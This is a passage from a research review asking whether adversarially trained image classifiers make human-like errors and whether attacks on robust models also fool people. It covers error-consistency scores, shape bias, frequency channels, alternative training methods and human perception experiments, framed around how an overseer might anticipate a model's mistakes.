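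The robust network was closer to human accuracy on eleven of the 17 sets and further away on six. The average distance barely changed, falling from 19.2 to 17.4 percentage points. Averaged over the sets, the highest κ these accuracies allow rose by a tenth, from about 0.59 to 0.65, while the network's actual κ rose by a third. If the actual κ had also risen by only a tenth, it would have gone from 0.179 to about 0.197. On this estimate, accuracy accounts for roughly 30% of ResNet-50's gain in κ.

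The change in accuracy may account for more of the transformer's gain in κ. The ordinary XCiT-S12 got 98.9% of the low-contrast pictures right, so its highest possible κ on that set was about 0.04. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy to 47.6%, which raised the maximum to about 0.64. By the same calculation over all 17 sets, accuracy accounts for around 60% of the transformer's gain.

These estimates are rough because the benchmark computes κ separately at each strength of distortion, whereas this calculation uses one accuracy per set, and because κ may not change in proportion to its maximum. Klein and colleagues' copying formula gives a different result. Its mismatch factor falls slightly for both networks after adversarial training, so under that formula, accuracy explains none of the gain.

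Geirhos and colleagues' results also allow a more direct comparison. They scored how far each model's accuracy was from people's by averaging the squared differences over all the sets. The control scored 0.086 and the network with a budget of 5 scored 0.087, so overall the two were almost equally far from human accuracy. However, their κ values were 0.178 and 0.240. An average can hide opposite changes in different sets, as the table above shows, but the difference in κ is hard to explain by accuracy alone.

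### One copy of each network

A more serious weakness is that both studies tested only one trained copy of each network at each budget. Training starts from random weights and involves many small choices, so two copies of the same design make somewhat different errors even without adversarial training.

The 2021 benchmark includes a second ordinary ResNet-50, from a different public library. Its κ was 0.208, compared with 0.178 for the control. Against this second network, the network with a budget of 3 gained 0.031 instead of 0.061, so half the apparent effect depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. The library's ResNet-18 had a κ 0.015 higher than the ResNet-18 that Gavrikov and colleagues used as a baseline, while its WideResNet-50-2 had a κ 0.016 lower than theirs. Some of these differences may reflect the training recipe rather than chance, but either way they are large enough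 to affect the comparison.

They are probably not large enough to remove the effect. The 2021 benchmark included 24 standard convolutional networks, the family that includes the ResNets, and the highest κ among them was 0.212. Every robust ResNet in Gavrikov and colleagues' comparison scored above that, as did the 2021 copies with budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The robust networks come from one release and share much of their training, but even so, it is unlikely that so many would exceed all 24 standard networks by luck.

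Neither study gave confidence intervals. In Klein and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2021 models, the networks with budgets of 5 and 3 ranked fifth and sixth of 52 by κ, the library's ResNet-50 ranked 19th, and the control ranked 40th. The overlapping intervals make the exact ranks unreliable, but only a direct test of the difference could settle whether the fifth and 40th networks differ. The safest reading is that adversarial training raised κ by about 0.03 to 0.06 in these networks. A better experiment would train several copies at each budget and compare them on pictures where people and models have similar accuracy.

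### Fine detail and coarse detail

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that adversarial training changes errors by making a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse detail. Researchers describe this in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly light and dark alternate across a picture. Textures such as fur and fabric are mostly high-frequency, while an object's overall outline depends on low frequencies.

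The argument is that ordinary networks rely heavily on texture, so an attacker can fool them by slightly altering fine detail. A network trained on such attacks should learn that fine detail is unreliable and give more weight to coarse structure. It should then classify by shape more often on cue-conflict pictures, where shape and texture point to different answers.

The same idea might explain the new weaknesses. Adversarial examples have nearly the same mix of frequencies as the photographs they come from, so training on them exposes a network to more of that mix and to no others. Gavrikov and colleagues measured the mix in each of the 17 sets. Low-contrast, rotated and noisy pictures differ from ordinary photographs, and robust networks did worse on all three. Eidolon and cue-conflict pictures are closer to ordinary photographs, and robust networks mostly held steady or improved on them.

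Gavrikov and colleagues accept that frequency does not explain everything. Pictures with altered colours have a normal mix of frequencies, but the robust ResNet-50 still did worse on them, at 90.7% compared with 95.6%. Blurred pictures have an unusual mix, yet the ℓ2 version did slightly better on them. The ResNets improved on restyled photographs, while the transformer got worse.

Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment is some of the best evidence that fine detail matters. Blurring the test pictures raised both shape bias and κ for almost every model they tried, not only for CLIP. An ordinary ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, reached a shape bias of 0.80 on blurred pictures. So removing fine detail from the pictures is enough to make a network's answers more human-like on this benchmark, and adversarial training may have a similar effect by making the network itself rely less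 on fine detail.

If so, the gain in κ might not hold for an overseer who has time to study fine detail. Neither study of adversarial training gave people more time to look, so this is a guess.

Other evidence counts against the idea that adversarial training simply shifts networks towards human vision. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which spatial frequencies people and networks depend on. They took 1,100 greyscale photographs, lowered the contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one of seven frequency bands at one of several strengths. Fourteen people, with no time limit, and 76 networks sorted the images into the usual 16 categories.

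The researchers measured how much noise in each band it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, recognition must depend on that band. A plot of sensitivity to noise across the bands forms a hump, and the hump's width is the width of the "channel" that the person or network uses.

The human channel was one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, in a transformer, to 5.98 octaves, in a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The highest frequency in the ResNet-50's channel was about 60 times the lowest. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to affect people's recognition can therefore still make a network fail.

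Subramanian and colleagues compared ten copies of ResNet-50, adversarially trained with budgets from 0 to 5, and found that the channel generally widened as robustness increased, moving further from the human width. This fits the results on noisy pictures, where the robust ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 26.1%, while people scored 55.4%.

It also makes the rise in shape bias harder to interpret. Across all 76 networks, those with narrower channels tended to have more shape bias, and people have both the narrowest channel and the most shape bias. Adversarial training goes against that pattern by raising shape bias while widening the channel. A robust network's preference for shape therefore probably does not come from using the same frequency band as people.

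The two accounts can both be true, because a network can give more weight to coarse structure and still be vulnerable to noise at many scales. Subramanian and colleagues found that the networks' channels were centred on low frequencies, which they regard as broadly consistent with earlier findings that robust models rely on coarse detail. The methods also differ. Blurring removes information from a picture, whereas masking adds interference, and the two give different results even in people.

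Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing fine detail during training may not be enough to produce a strong shape bias. They trained networks on pictures that gradually became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint contrasts, imitating how human vision develops from birth. One version of the full programme gave a shape bias of 0.85. Imitating only the development of sharpness, which means training on blurred pictures first, raised shape bias from 0.34 to just 0.41, while imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73. The robust ResNet-50 also lost the most accuracy at low contrast, so contrast may deserve as much attention as frequency in explaining how these networks differ from people.

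### Newer models and newer analyses

The before-and-after comparisons use networks that are weak by current standards. The ℓ∞ version of ResNet-50 classified 63.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 79.7% for the best of four robust models in Reznik and colleagues' 2026 study. The errors of newer models could be more or less human-like. A more accurate robust model may have lost less of its ability to handle faint or rotated pictures, but it could also exceed human accuracy on other sets, which would lower the maximum κ it can reach.

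In their 2026 analysis of the same human data, Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of model families by resemblance to people changed between mild and severe distortions, which is another reason to doubt a single average. An average κ for a robust model could likewise combine a clear gain at one level of difficulty with a loss at another. This seems quite likely because adversarial training affected accuracy so unevenly.

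Reznik and colleagues used a different method to compare newer robust models with people. On pictures designed to make robust models disagree, 17 such models gave the same answer as a person 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

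## Do other kinds of robustness training bring errors closer to human ones?

Some other kinds of training bring errors closer to human ones, a few by more than adversarial training does, but none reaches the human ceiling of κ = 0.43 on the 2021 benchmark. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's κ to about 0.24. CLIP, trained on captioned images, reached 0.28, and Imagen, an image generator adapted into a classifier, reached 0.31. Accuracy predicts κ poorly; the most accurate of the 52 models in 2021 ranked 45th by κ.

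### Training for shape

A network trained on restyled pictures relies more on shape, because texture no longer helps it identify the object. In a supplement to their 2020 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used the cue-conflict pictures to compare networks trained on different amounts of restyled pictures.

| Shape bias | κ with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
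| 81.4% | 0.195 |

The row with a κ of 0.068 appears to be the ordinary ResNet-50, which had the same score in the main experiment. People had a κ of 0.331 with one another on these pictures, so the most shape-biased network closed almost half the gap between the ordinary ResNet-50 and people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks that rely on shape make more human-like errors.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the shape answer counts as correct on cue-conflict pictures. A network that chooses shape more often is more accurate by definition, which raises the highest κ it can reach. The supplement does not give the shape-trained network's accuracy. If the network chose the shape on 40% of pictures, its maximum κ would be about 0.32; at 60%, it would be about 0.60. Its actual κ would then be between a third and three-fifths of the maximum. The ordinary ResNet-50 already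 reached nearly three-fifths of its own maximum, which was 0.12.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) ran a more informative test, on all 17 sets of the benchmark, in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with random noise of varying strength. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% and its κ from 0.21 to 0.24, while its accuracy hardly changed. Adversarial training achieved about as much over the same kind of baseline. When they added noise to the test pictures as well, shape bias rose further, to 78%, but κ fell to 0.18 and accuracy to 43%.

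CLIP shows the same mismatch. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each category. With one wording per category, it had a shape bias of 80% and a κ of 0.26. With 80 wordings per category, its shape bias fell to 57% but its κ rose to 0.28. So a model can become more like people in preferring shape without becoming more like them in which pictures it gets wrong.

### Larger and more varied training sets

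A network's training data seems to affect its errors more than its design does. In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with VGG-16, an older and quite different design trained on the same photographs. The κ between the two networks was 0.68 on line drawings. It was only 0.10 between the ordinary ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures. The pattern was weaker on silhouettes, where the two figures were 0.71 and 0.67.

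Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same dataset learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in that dataset but not elsewhere. The date stamp on the heron photographs is one example. A larger and more varied dataset might contain fewer shortcuts.

The benchmark included several models trained on such collections. BiT-M used 14 million labelled pictures, the SWSL models used 940 million with looser labels, Noisy Student used 300 million labelled by another network, and CLIP used 400 million with text from the web. The last column below gives an estimate of how many of a model's errors the average person also makes, calculated as for the adversarially trained networks.

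| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people | Errors per 1,000 | Shared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 | 441 | 193 (44%) |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (ℓ2 budget 3) | 1.3 million | 53.0% | 0.239 | 470 | 207 (44%) |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 | 323 | 165 (51%) |
| ResNeXt-101, SWSL | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 | 302 | 167 (55%) |
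| ResNet-101, BiT-M | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 | 328 | 171 (52%) |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 | 292 | 165 (57%) |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 | 171 | 108 (63%) |

Training on more pictures does not reliably raise κ. The SWSL version of ResNet-50 was trained on hundreds of times as many pictures as the ordinary version, but its κ was almost the same. Two vision transformers had slightly lower κ after training on 14 million pictures than after training on ImageNet alone (0.206 against 0.222 for the larger, 0.209 against 0.223 for the smaller). In a regression across all 52 models, larger training sets did go with higher κ, but the regression put all training sets bigger than ImageNet in one group.

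Geirhos and colleagues tried to work out what made CLIP different. It might have had better labels, since about 6% of ImageNet's are wrong. They had CLIP relabel all the ImageNet pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but neither its accuracy nor its κ improved much. CLIP's training method, which matches pictures to text, might also have explained the difference, but a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the unfamiliar pictures. They concluded that the method and the transformer design matter in combination. The source of CLIP's training pictures could also matter, and none of these experiments isolated it.

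Noisy Student has the lowest κ in the table but also the largest share of errors on pictures that people miss too. Both can be true because κ compares errors only among pictures with the same kind and strength of distortion. Noisy Student probably makes most of its errors under distortions that are also hard for people, which would produce a large overlap even though its errors match human errors only weakly within any one condition.

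An overseer of such a model could predict which conditions make it unreliable, but not which pictures it would get wrong in those conditions. Out of every 1,000 pictures, Noisy Student gets about 60 wrong that the average person recognises, compared with about 250 for the ordinary ResNet-50. By that count, Noisy Student would surprise an overseer least often, even though its errors are the least human-like according to κ.

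### Where accuracy predicts human-like errors

On five of the benchmark's 17 sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred photographs), people were more robust than the models, and Geirhos and colleagues found that a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ. On the other twelve, which include low-contrast, noisy and rotated pictures, the better models had overtaken people, and more robust models were no more consistent with people than less robust ones.

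The limits on κ probably explain part of this split. When a network's accuracy on line drawings improves from 14% to 70%, its highest possible κ rises from about 0.05 to 0.52. On low-contrast pictures, where strong networks already beat people, further gains in accuracy lower the highest possible κ.

A higher maximum allows a higher κ but doesn't guarantee one. For some models, κ did rise. On sketches, CLIP and the SWSL models were the first whose errors agreed more with people's than with those of standard models. These networks evidently no longer failed on many sketches that people find easy, but still failed on the ones that people find hard.

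The split also limits how far newer results generalise. The four commercial models that Athreya and Malladi found at the human ceiling reached it on silhouettes, which belong to the group where κ tends to rise as accuracy improves. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, make errors closer to human ones than ImageNet-trained networks do, but it compared them on cue-conflict pictures, which are also in that group. Neither result shows that the same models fail like people on noisy or rotated pictures.

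### Generative classifiers

Text-to-image models learn to produce pictures from descriptions. Nobody trains them to classify, but Jaini and colleagues found a way to make them do it. For a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, the procedure has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. Have the model reconstruct the picture from the noisy version, guided by a text such as "A bad photo of a dog".
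3. Repeat this for each of the 16 categories, at many noise levels.
4. Choose the category whose reconstructions are closest to the original picture.

In symbols, the chosen label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\big\|x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where *x* is the test picture, *x*ₜ is the same picture with noise ε at level *t*, and x̃ is the reconstruction for category *y*. The weight *w*ₜ makes lightly noised versions count for more. The idea is that a model guided towards "dog" will rebuild a dog more faithfully than a model guided towards "clock", even if the dog has the texture of a clock.

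Jaini and colleagues tested two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and a third image generator, Parti, which can directly compute how probable an image is for a given text.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP (80 wordings) | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |

Imagen had the highest κ of any model in the comparison, about halfway from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the human ceiling. The other two generators did not share this gain. Stable Diffusion scored below CLIP, and Parti was level with the adversarially trained networks. On cue-conflict pictures, however, all three generators' errors were more like people's than like those of conventional classifiers.

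Part of Imagen's lead may come from the low resolution of its test pictures. Jaini and colleagues shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels for Imagen but gave Stable Diffusion 512 × 512 pixels. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, as blurring does, and in Wolff and colleagues' experiment, blurring alone raised CLIP's κ well above Imagen's. A fair test would give every model equally detailed pictures. The generators also differed in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of generative training.

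The same experiments compared three versions of ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. The most accurate version (83.7%) had a κ of 0.197, while the least accurate (63.9%) had a κ of 0.281. The maximum possible κ falls at high accuracy, which may account for some of this difference, but the result again shows that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most human-like.

An overseer might be able to foresee what a generative classifier will fail to recognise by asking it to draw. All three generative classifiers were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also struggled to draw an upside-down dog. Jaini and colleagues suggest the reverse, using classification tests to find flaws in image generation. The drawing check has little practical use for now, because generative classifiers need at least one reconstruction per category and are far too slow for ordinary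 work.

### Training on human judgements

A more direct approach is to train a model on what people say about pictures, including their doubts. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements from about 2,500 people on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per picture. Participants had no time limit.

Ordinary training gives the network one correct label per picture. Peterson and colleagues used the whole spread of answers instead. If 40 of 50 people say "cat" and 10 say "dog", the target is 80% cat and 20% dog. The loss for a picture *x* is

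$$-\sum_{c} p_{\text{human}}(c\mid x)\,\log p_{\theta}(c\mid x)$$

where the sum runs over the ten categories, *p*_human is the share of people who chose category *c*, and *p*_θ is the probability that the network gives it. The loss is smallest when the network's probabilities match the human shares.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs this way. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar test set. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right. That would help an overseer decide which outputs to check, whether or not the errors were human-like.

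The networks also learned which individual pictures people find ambiguous. For VGG, the loss measured against human answers was 0.54 after further training on ordinary labels, but fell to 0.42 when the targets reflected only how people confuse whole categories, and to 0.34 when each picture had its own human target. This is close to matching human errors picture by picture, but a network could match human uncertainty well and still make its few outright errors on different pictures from people. Peterson and colleagues reported accuracy, confidence and fit to the human answers, but not κ.

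Their method also carries a risk for oversight. If 40 of 50 people mistake a cat for a dog, the training target is mostly "dog", and the network learns the mistake along with the uncertainty. Such cases are rare with clear photographs, but they would matter more in tasks where most people are often wrong.

AligNet, a later method from Google DeepMind, uses human judgements about similarity instead of labels. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started from an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one that fits least with the others. Few such judgements exist compared with the millions of pictures in a training set, so they used a teacher model to produce more:

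1. They adjusted a large vision model until its similarities between pictures reproduced human choices and human uncertainty. This teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out triplets, where the highest achievable score was about 66.7%.
2. The teacher sorted ImageNet pictures into broad groups. A program then drew triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another, and the teacher estimated how likely each picture was to be the odd one out.
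3. They trained other vision models further to reproduce the teacher's estimates, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The training changed how the models group images. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but after the training it placed them near other animals. To test the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, the models' agreement with the majority answer rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time, a figure that models can exceed, as they can with κ.

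The models also became unsure about the triplets that people answered slowly. For the broad categories, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This may help people anticipate failures more than the similarity scores do, because people can often tell when a judgement is taking them a long time.

None of these results shows that the models misclassify the same pictures as people, because the main experiments measured similarity judgements, response times and classification accuracy, and did not compare errors picture by picture. The closest evidence comes from ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people classify better. Every model's accuracy on it rose, by up to 9.5 percentage points, so the training removed some errors that people would not make. It may also have changed the remaining errors.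 A model that groups lizards with animals seems more likely to mistake a lizard for a frog than for a leaf, which would make the error easier to understand but harder to notice.

Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the paper's publication in *Nature*, called the work a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems. But Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgement is full of flaws and that perfect alignment with human performance may not always be desirable. They leave open how a model could learn from human knowledge without learning human mistakes.

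### Mild and severe distortion

A model can resemble people on slightly degraded pictures and stop resembling them on badly degraded ones. To compare different distortions fairly, Xu and colleagues defined difficulty by its effect on people, in their 2026 analysis of the benchmark data. They first converted each person's accuracy *a* to a logit, *l* = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out scores close to 100%. They then calculated

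$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}}$$

where the bars denote averages over people and *s* is the standard deviation on clear pictures. The average logit on clear pictures was about 2.14, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone scored 66% on a distorted set, the average logit there would be 0.66 and Δ would be about −5.3. Blur and low contrast with the same Δ are equally hard for people, however different they look.

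A clustering method sorted the conditions into four regimes: close to normal, mild, severe and extreme. In the extreme regime people were only guessing, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the model comparison. For the mild and severe regimes, they averaged each model's κ and misclassification agreement with people and divided the result by the agreement between people.

Vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently human-like across mild and severe distortion. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers under mild distortion but less so under severe distortion, where transformers matched the vision-language models. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and results both support the order given here.) Under heavy blur and noise, κ between convolutional networks and people was close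 to zero.

Differences in accuracy may again explain part of the reversal. Transformers were often more accurate than the other models on easier pictures, which can lower their maximum possible κ, while convolutional networks recognised so little under heavy blur that their κ could hardly have been higher. Dividing by the agreement between people corrects for neither effect. But the limit on κ cannot explain why convolutional networks also rarely gave the same wrong answers as people under severe distortion.

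The advantage of vision-language models is harder to explain because they trained on far larger collections of pictures and text, while most of the other models trained only on ImageNet. Design still played some part, since the versions of CLIP built on convolutional networks were more human-like under mild distortion than under severe distortion, as were convolutional networks trained without text. The group of transformers also included a convolutional network, EfficientNet, but one model out of nine is unlikely to have changed the ranking.

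For an overseer, the main consequence is that a good match with human errors on easy material does not carry over to hard material. Suppose the warden checks a convolutional network on photographs taken in light mist and finds that it confuses the same animals he does. He could then choose which of those photographs to check by how hard he finds them. In thick fog the same rule could fail badly, because the network might misidentify animals he can still make out. He would have to compare its errors with his own again on photographs taken in thick fog.

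## When an attack fools a robust model, does it fool people too?

Attacks on robust models fool people much more often than attacks on ordinary models do, because they usually have to change something people can see. When researchers checked the pictures that had fooled a leading robust model, though, people could still recognise the original object in about 70% of them.

### Why attacks on robust models are visible

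An attack can fool an ordinary network with changes that look like faint noise. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a typical perturbation has no structure people recognise, even when magnified.

Adversarial training makes such attacks harder. When a faint pattern within the perturbation budget changes the network's answer, training adjusts the weights so that the pattern matters less. The features that still matter afterwards are mostly those that a small change can't easily hide or imitate, such as the outline of a muzzle. An attacker can then either exceed the budget or alter those features within it, and both make the picture more likely to look different to a person.

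*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) compares robustly trained and standard networks used as models of brain regions. In models of the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, shifting the predicted response took much larger changes to a picture with robustly trained networks than with standard ones. These changes made the picture look more or less like a face. With standard networks, even the most robust of them, the picture did not visibly change.

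### Attacks on ordinary models

People are not completely immune to attacks on ordinary models. Elsayed and colleagues had 38 people choose between two categories, such as cat and dog, after seeing a picture for about 70 milliseconds. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255. To make them more likely to affect people, the researchers designed each one to fool ten networks, some with an added layer that imitated the blur at the edge of human vision. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture.

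Most people made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the control: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment and gives an average increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

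They then removed the time limit and used fainter perturbations. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants compared two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the pictures showed neither of the categories in question, so participants might have to choose the more cat-like of two versions of an omelette picture. With changes of at most two steps, they picked the version favoured by the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time.

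This effect is real but very small. When participants only had to say what was in a single picture, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. An overseer looking at such a picture would therefore usually catch the model's mistake.

### Mistakes that people find reasonable

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) ran an early test of whether robustness training changes this, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Instead of training on attacked pictures, they added a penalty to the loss:

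$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* measures how quickly the loss changes as the picture changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is related to adversarial training because a small ℓ2 change of size ε can raise the loss by at most about ε times the length of this gradient. Reducing the gradient therefore limits how much a small attack can raise the loss.

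Researchers altered pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN) until three kinds of network each gave a chosen wrong answer. Eleven people each saw 30 of the resulting pictures. Without knowing the original digit, they wrote down the two answers they thought a reasonable classifier was most likely to give, or marked the picture as unrecognisable. The "distilled" network below was trained on another network's probabilities, a method previously proposed as a defence.

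| Digits | Network | Attack's answer was people's first choice | Mistake counted as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Handwritten | distilled | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Handwritten | gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| House numbers | ordinary | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| House numbers | distilled | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| House numbers | gradient penalty | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The gradient penalty made the mistakes look more reasonable on both sets, but the evidence is weak. Each row is based on only about 55 judgements, and the differences between the ordinary and penalised networks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). A mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant found the picture unrecognisable, so an attack that ruined a picture would raise the score. The attacks on handwritten digits kept changing pixels until they succeeded, so the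 pictures that fooled a more resistant network were probably more heavily altered.

Ross and Doshi-Velez did not show people any attacks on adversarially trained networks. They suspected that adversarial training would not bring the same benefit, but they trained their networks on single-step attacks, which gives little protection against stronger attacks such as PGD.

### Using robust networks to change what people see

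In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a larger test that compared perturbations of the same size. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and three copies adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10 to design changes to photographs. Online, 119 people viewed the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and assigned each one to one of nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

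The largest changes in the main comparison had an ℓ2 size of 30, equivalent to moving every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. People can still recognise a picture after random changes of this size, and two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But 30 is ten times the largest change the most effective network was trained to resist.

The changes in the first experiment were designed to make the network give any wrong answer. Those designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With those designed using the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

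The second experiment tested whether altered photographs could lead people to choose a particular wrong category. People chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture from the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect. When the method was applied to arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, people chose the target 55% of the time. With pure noise they chose it 70% of the time, although the altered noise often looked unconvincing. People had to choose one of nine categories, so they may sometimes have picked the target only because it was the best option available.

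The 60% is better evidence than the 90% that people and models make the same mistakes. In the first experiment, a person could answer "cat" while the network output "frog", and both would count as wrong. In the second, people often gave the same wrong answer as the network.

The disruption was much the same whether people saw the pictures for 100 or 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing is unlikely to be its only cause. An overseer may look for much longer than 800 milliseconds, though.

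Stronger adversarial training did not always make a network's image changes affect people more. The network trained at a budget of 3 was somewhat more effective than the one trained at 10 and much more effective than the one trained at 1. The gain in κ on unattacked pictures also levelled off at higher budgets. Networks trained under the ℓ∞ norm, the more common choice on public leaderboards, were significantly worse at steering people towards a target. Gaziv and colleagues tested only ResNet-50, so other designs may behave differently.

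### When the original label no longer fits

If an attack turns a picture of a horse into what most people would call a dog, a model that answers "dog" is not obviously wrong. Robustness tests still count the answer as a mistake because they keep the original label, "horse".

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how often attacks that fool a robust model also fool people in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 73.71% of attacked pictures correctly at ε = 8/255, the best result at the time. The attacks fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team classified all 2,629 attacked pictures and rated their confidence in each answer, as did GPT-4. The three people then classified the original versions.

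On average, people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right, 25% lower than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. They divided the remaining, invalid pictures into deceptive ones, where most judges gave the same wrong answer as the network, and ambiguous ones, where no object was clear.

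| Result for the attacked picture | Pictures out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, picture still valid | 1,902 |
| Network wrong, picture ambiguous | about 440 |
| Network wrong, picture deceptive | about 280 |

About 28% of the network's apparent errors were on pictures whose label was arguably no longer correct, and about 11% were on pictures that misled most people in the same way, so scores on this benchmark somewhat understate how robust the best models are. But removing the invalid pictures raised the network's accuracy only to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. People could still have caught most of the network's errors under attack.

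The exact shares are uncertain. The three people knew that the pictures had been attacked, which may have made them suspicious of the obvious answer. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, so some were hard to recognise even before the attack. The experiment also didn't include attacks on an ordinary network, so it can't show how much of the overlap came from robustness training. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment did include them, and its results suggest that much of the overlap came from that training.

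Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would classify 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked pictures correctly, assuming they made no mistakes on the pictures that the network got right. This is close to the limit of about 90% that they predicted for networks with unlimited training data and computing power. They take the match as evidence that invalid pictures keep networks from reaching 100%. That may be right, but the human figure depends on which network the attacks targeted, and it does not measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

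Invalid labels can affect training as well as testing. In one example, an attack of the kind used during training made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, but the label stayed "horse". The original argument for human-like robust models assumed that people don't notice the changes the model learns to ignore. When people do notice them, adversarial training teaches the model to give an answer they might reject. Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

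Fort (2025) describes two similar cases in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The model combined predictions from many layers of a network and from several resolutions of each picture. An attack at ε = 8/255 changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" on one picture and from "sea" to "mountain" on another, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of categories mostly agreed with the new answers. Two pictures are only anecdotal evidence. The note is mainly about an error in an earlier attack on the same kind of model, which measured each round's changes from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the total could reach 20 times the stated limit. Errors like this are a reason to check how large an attack was.

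Whether the label on a deceptive picture is wrong depends on what the label is for. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a badger until both the model and the warden of a nature reserve see a heron. "Heron" may now describe the picture correctly. But the warden wants to know which animals live in the reserve, so for that purpose both are wrong, and looking at the picture again will not reveal the mistake.

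Elsayed and colleagues could avoid this problem because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. They warned that anyone whose attack fooled people with unlimited time would need a better source of truth than human labels. For an overseer, that might be a second camera or the untouched original file.

### Which parts of the picture the attack changes

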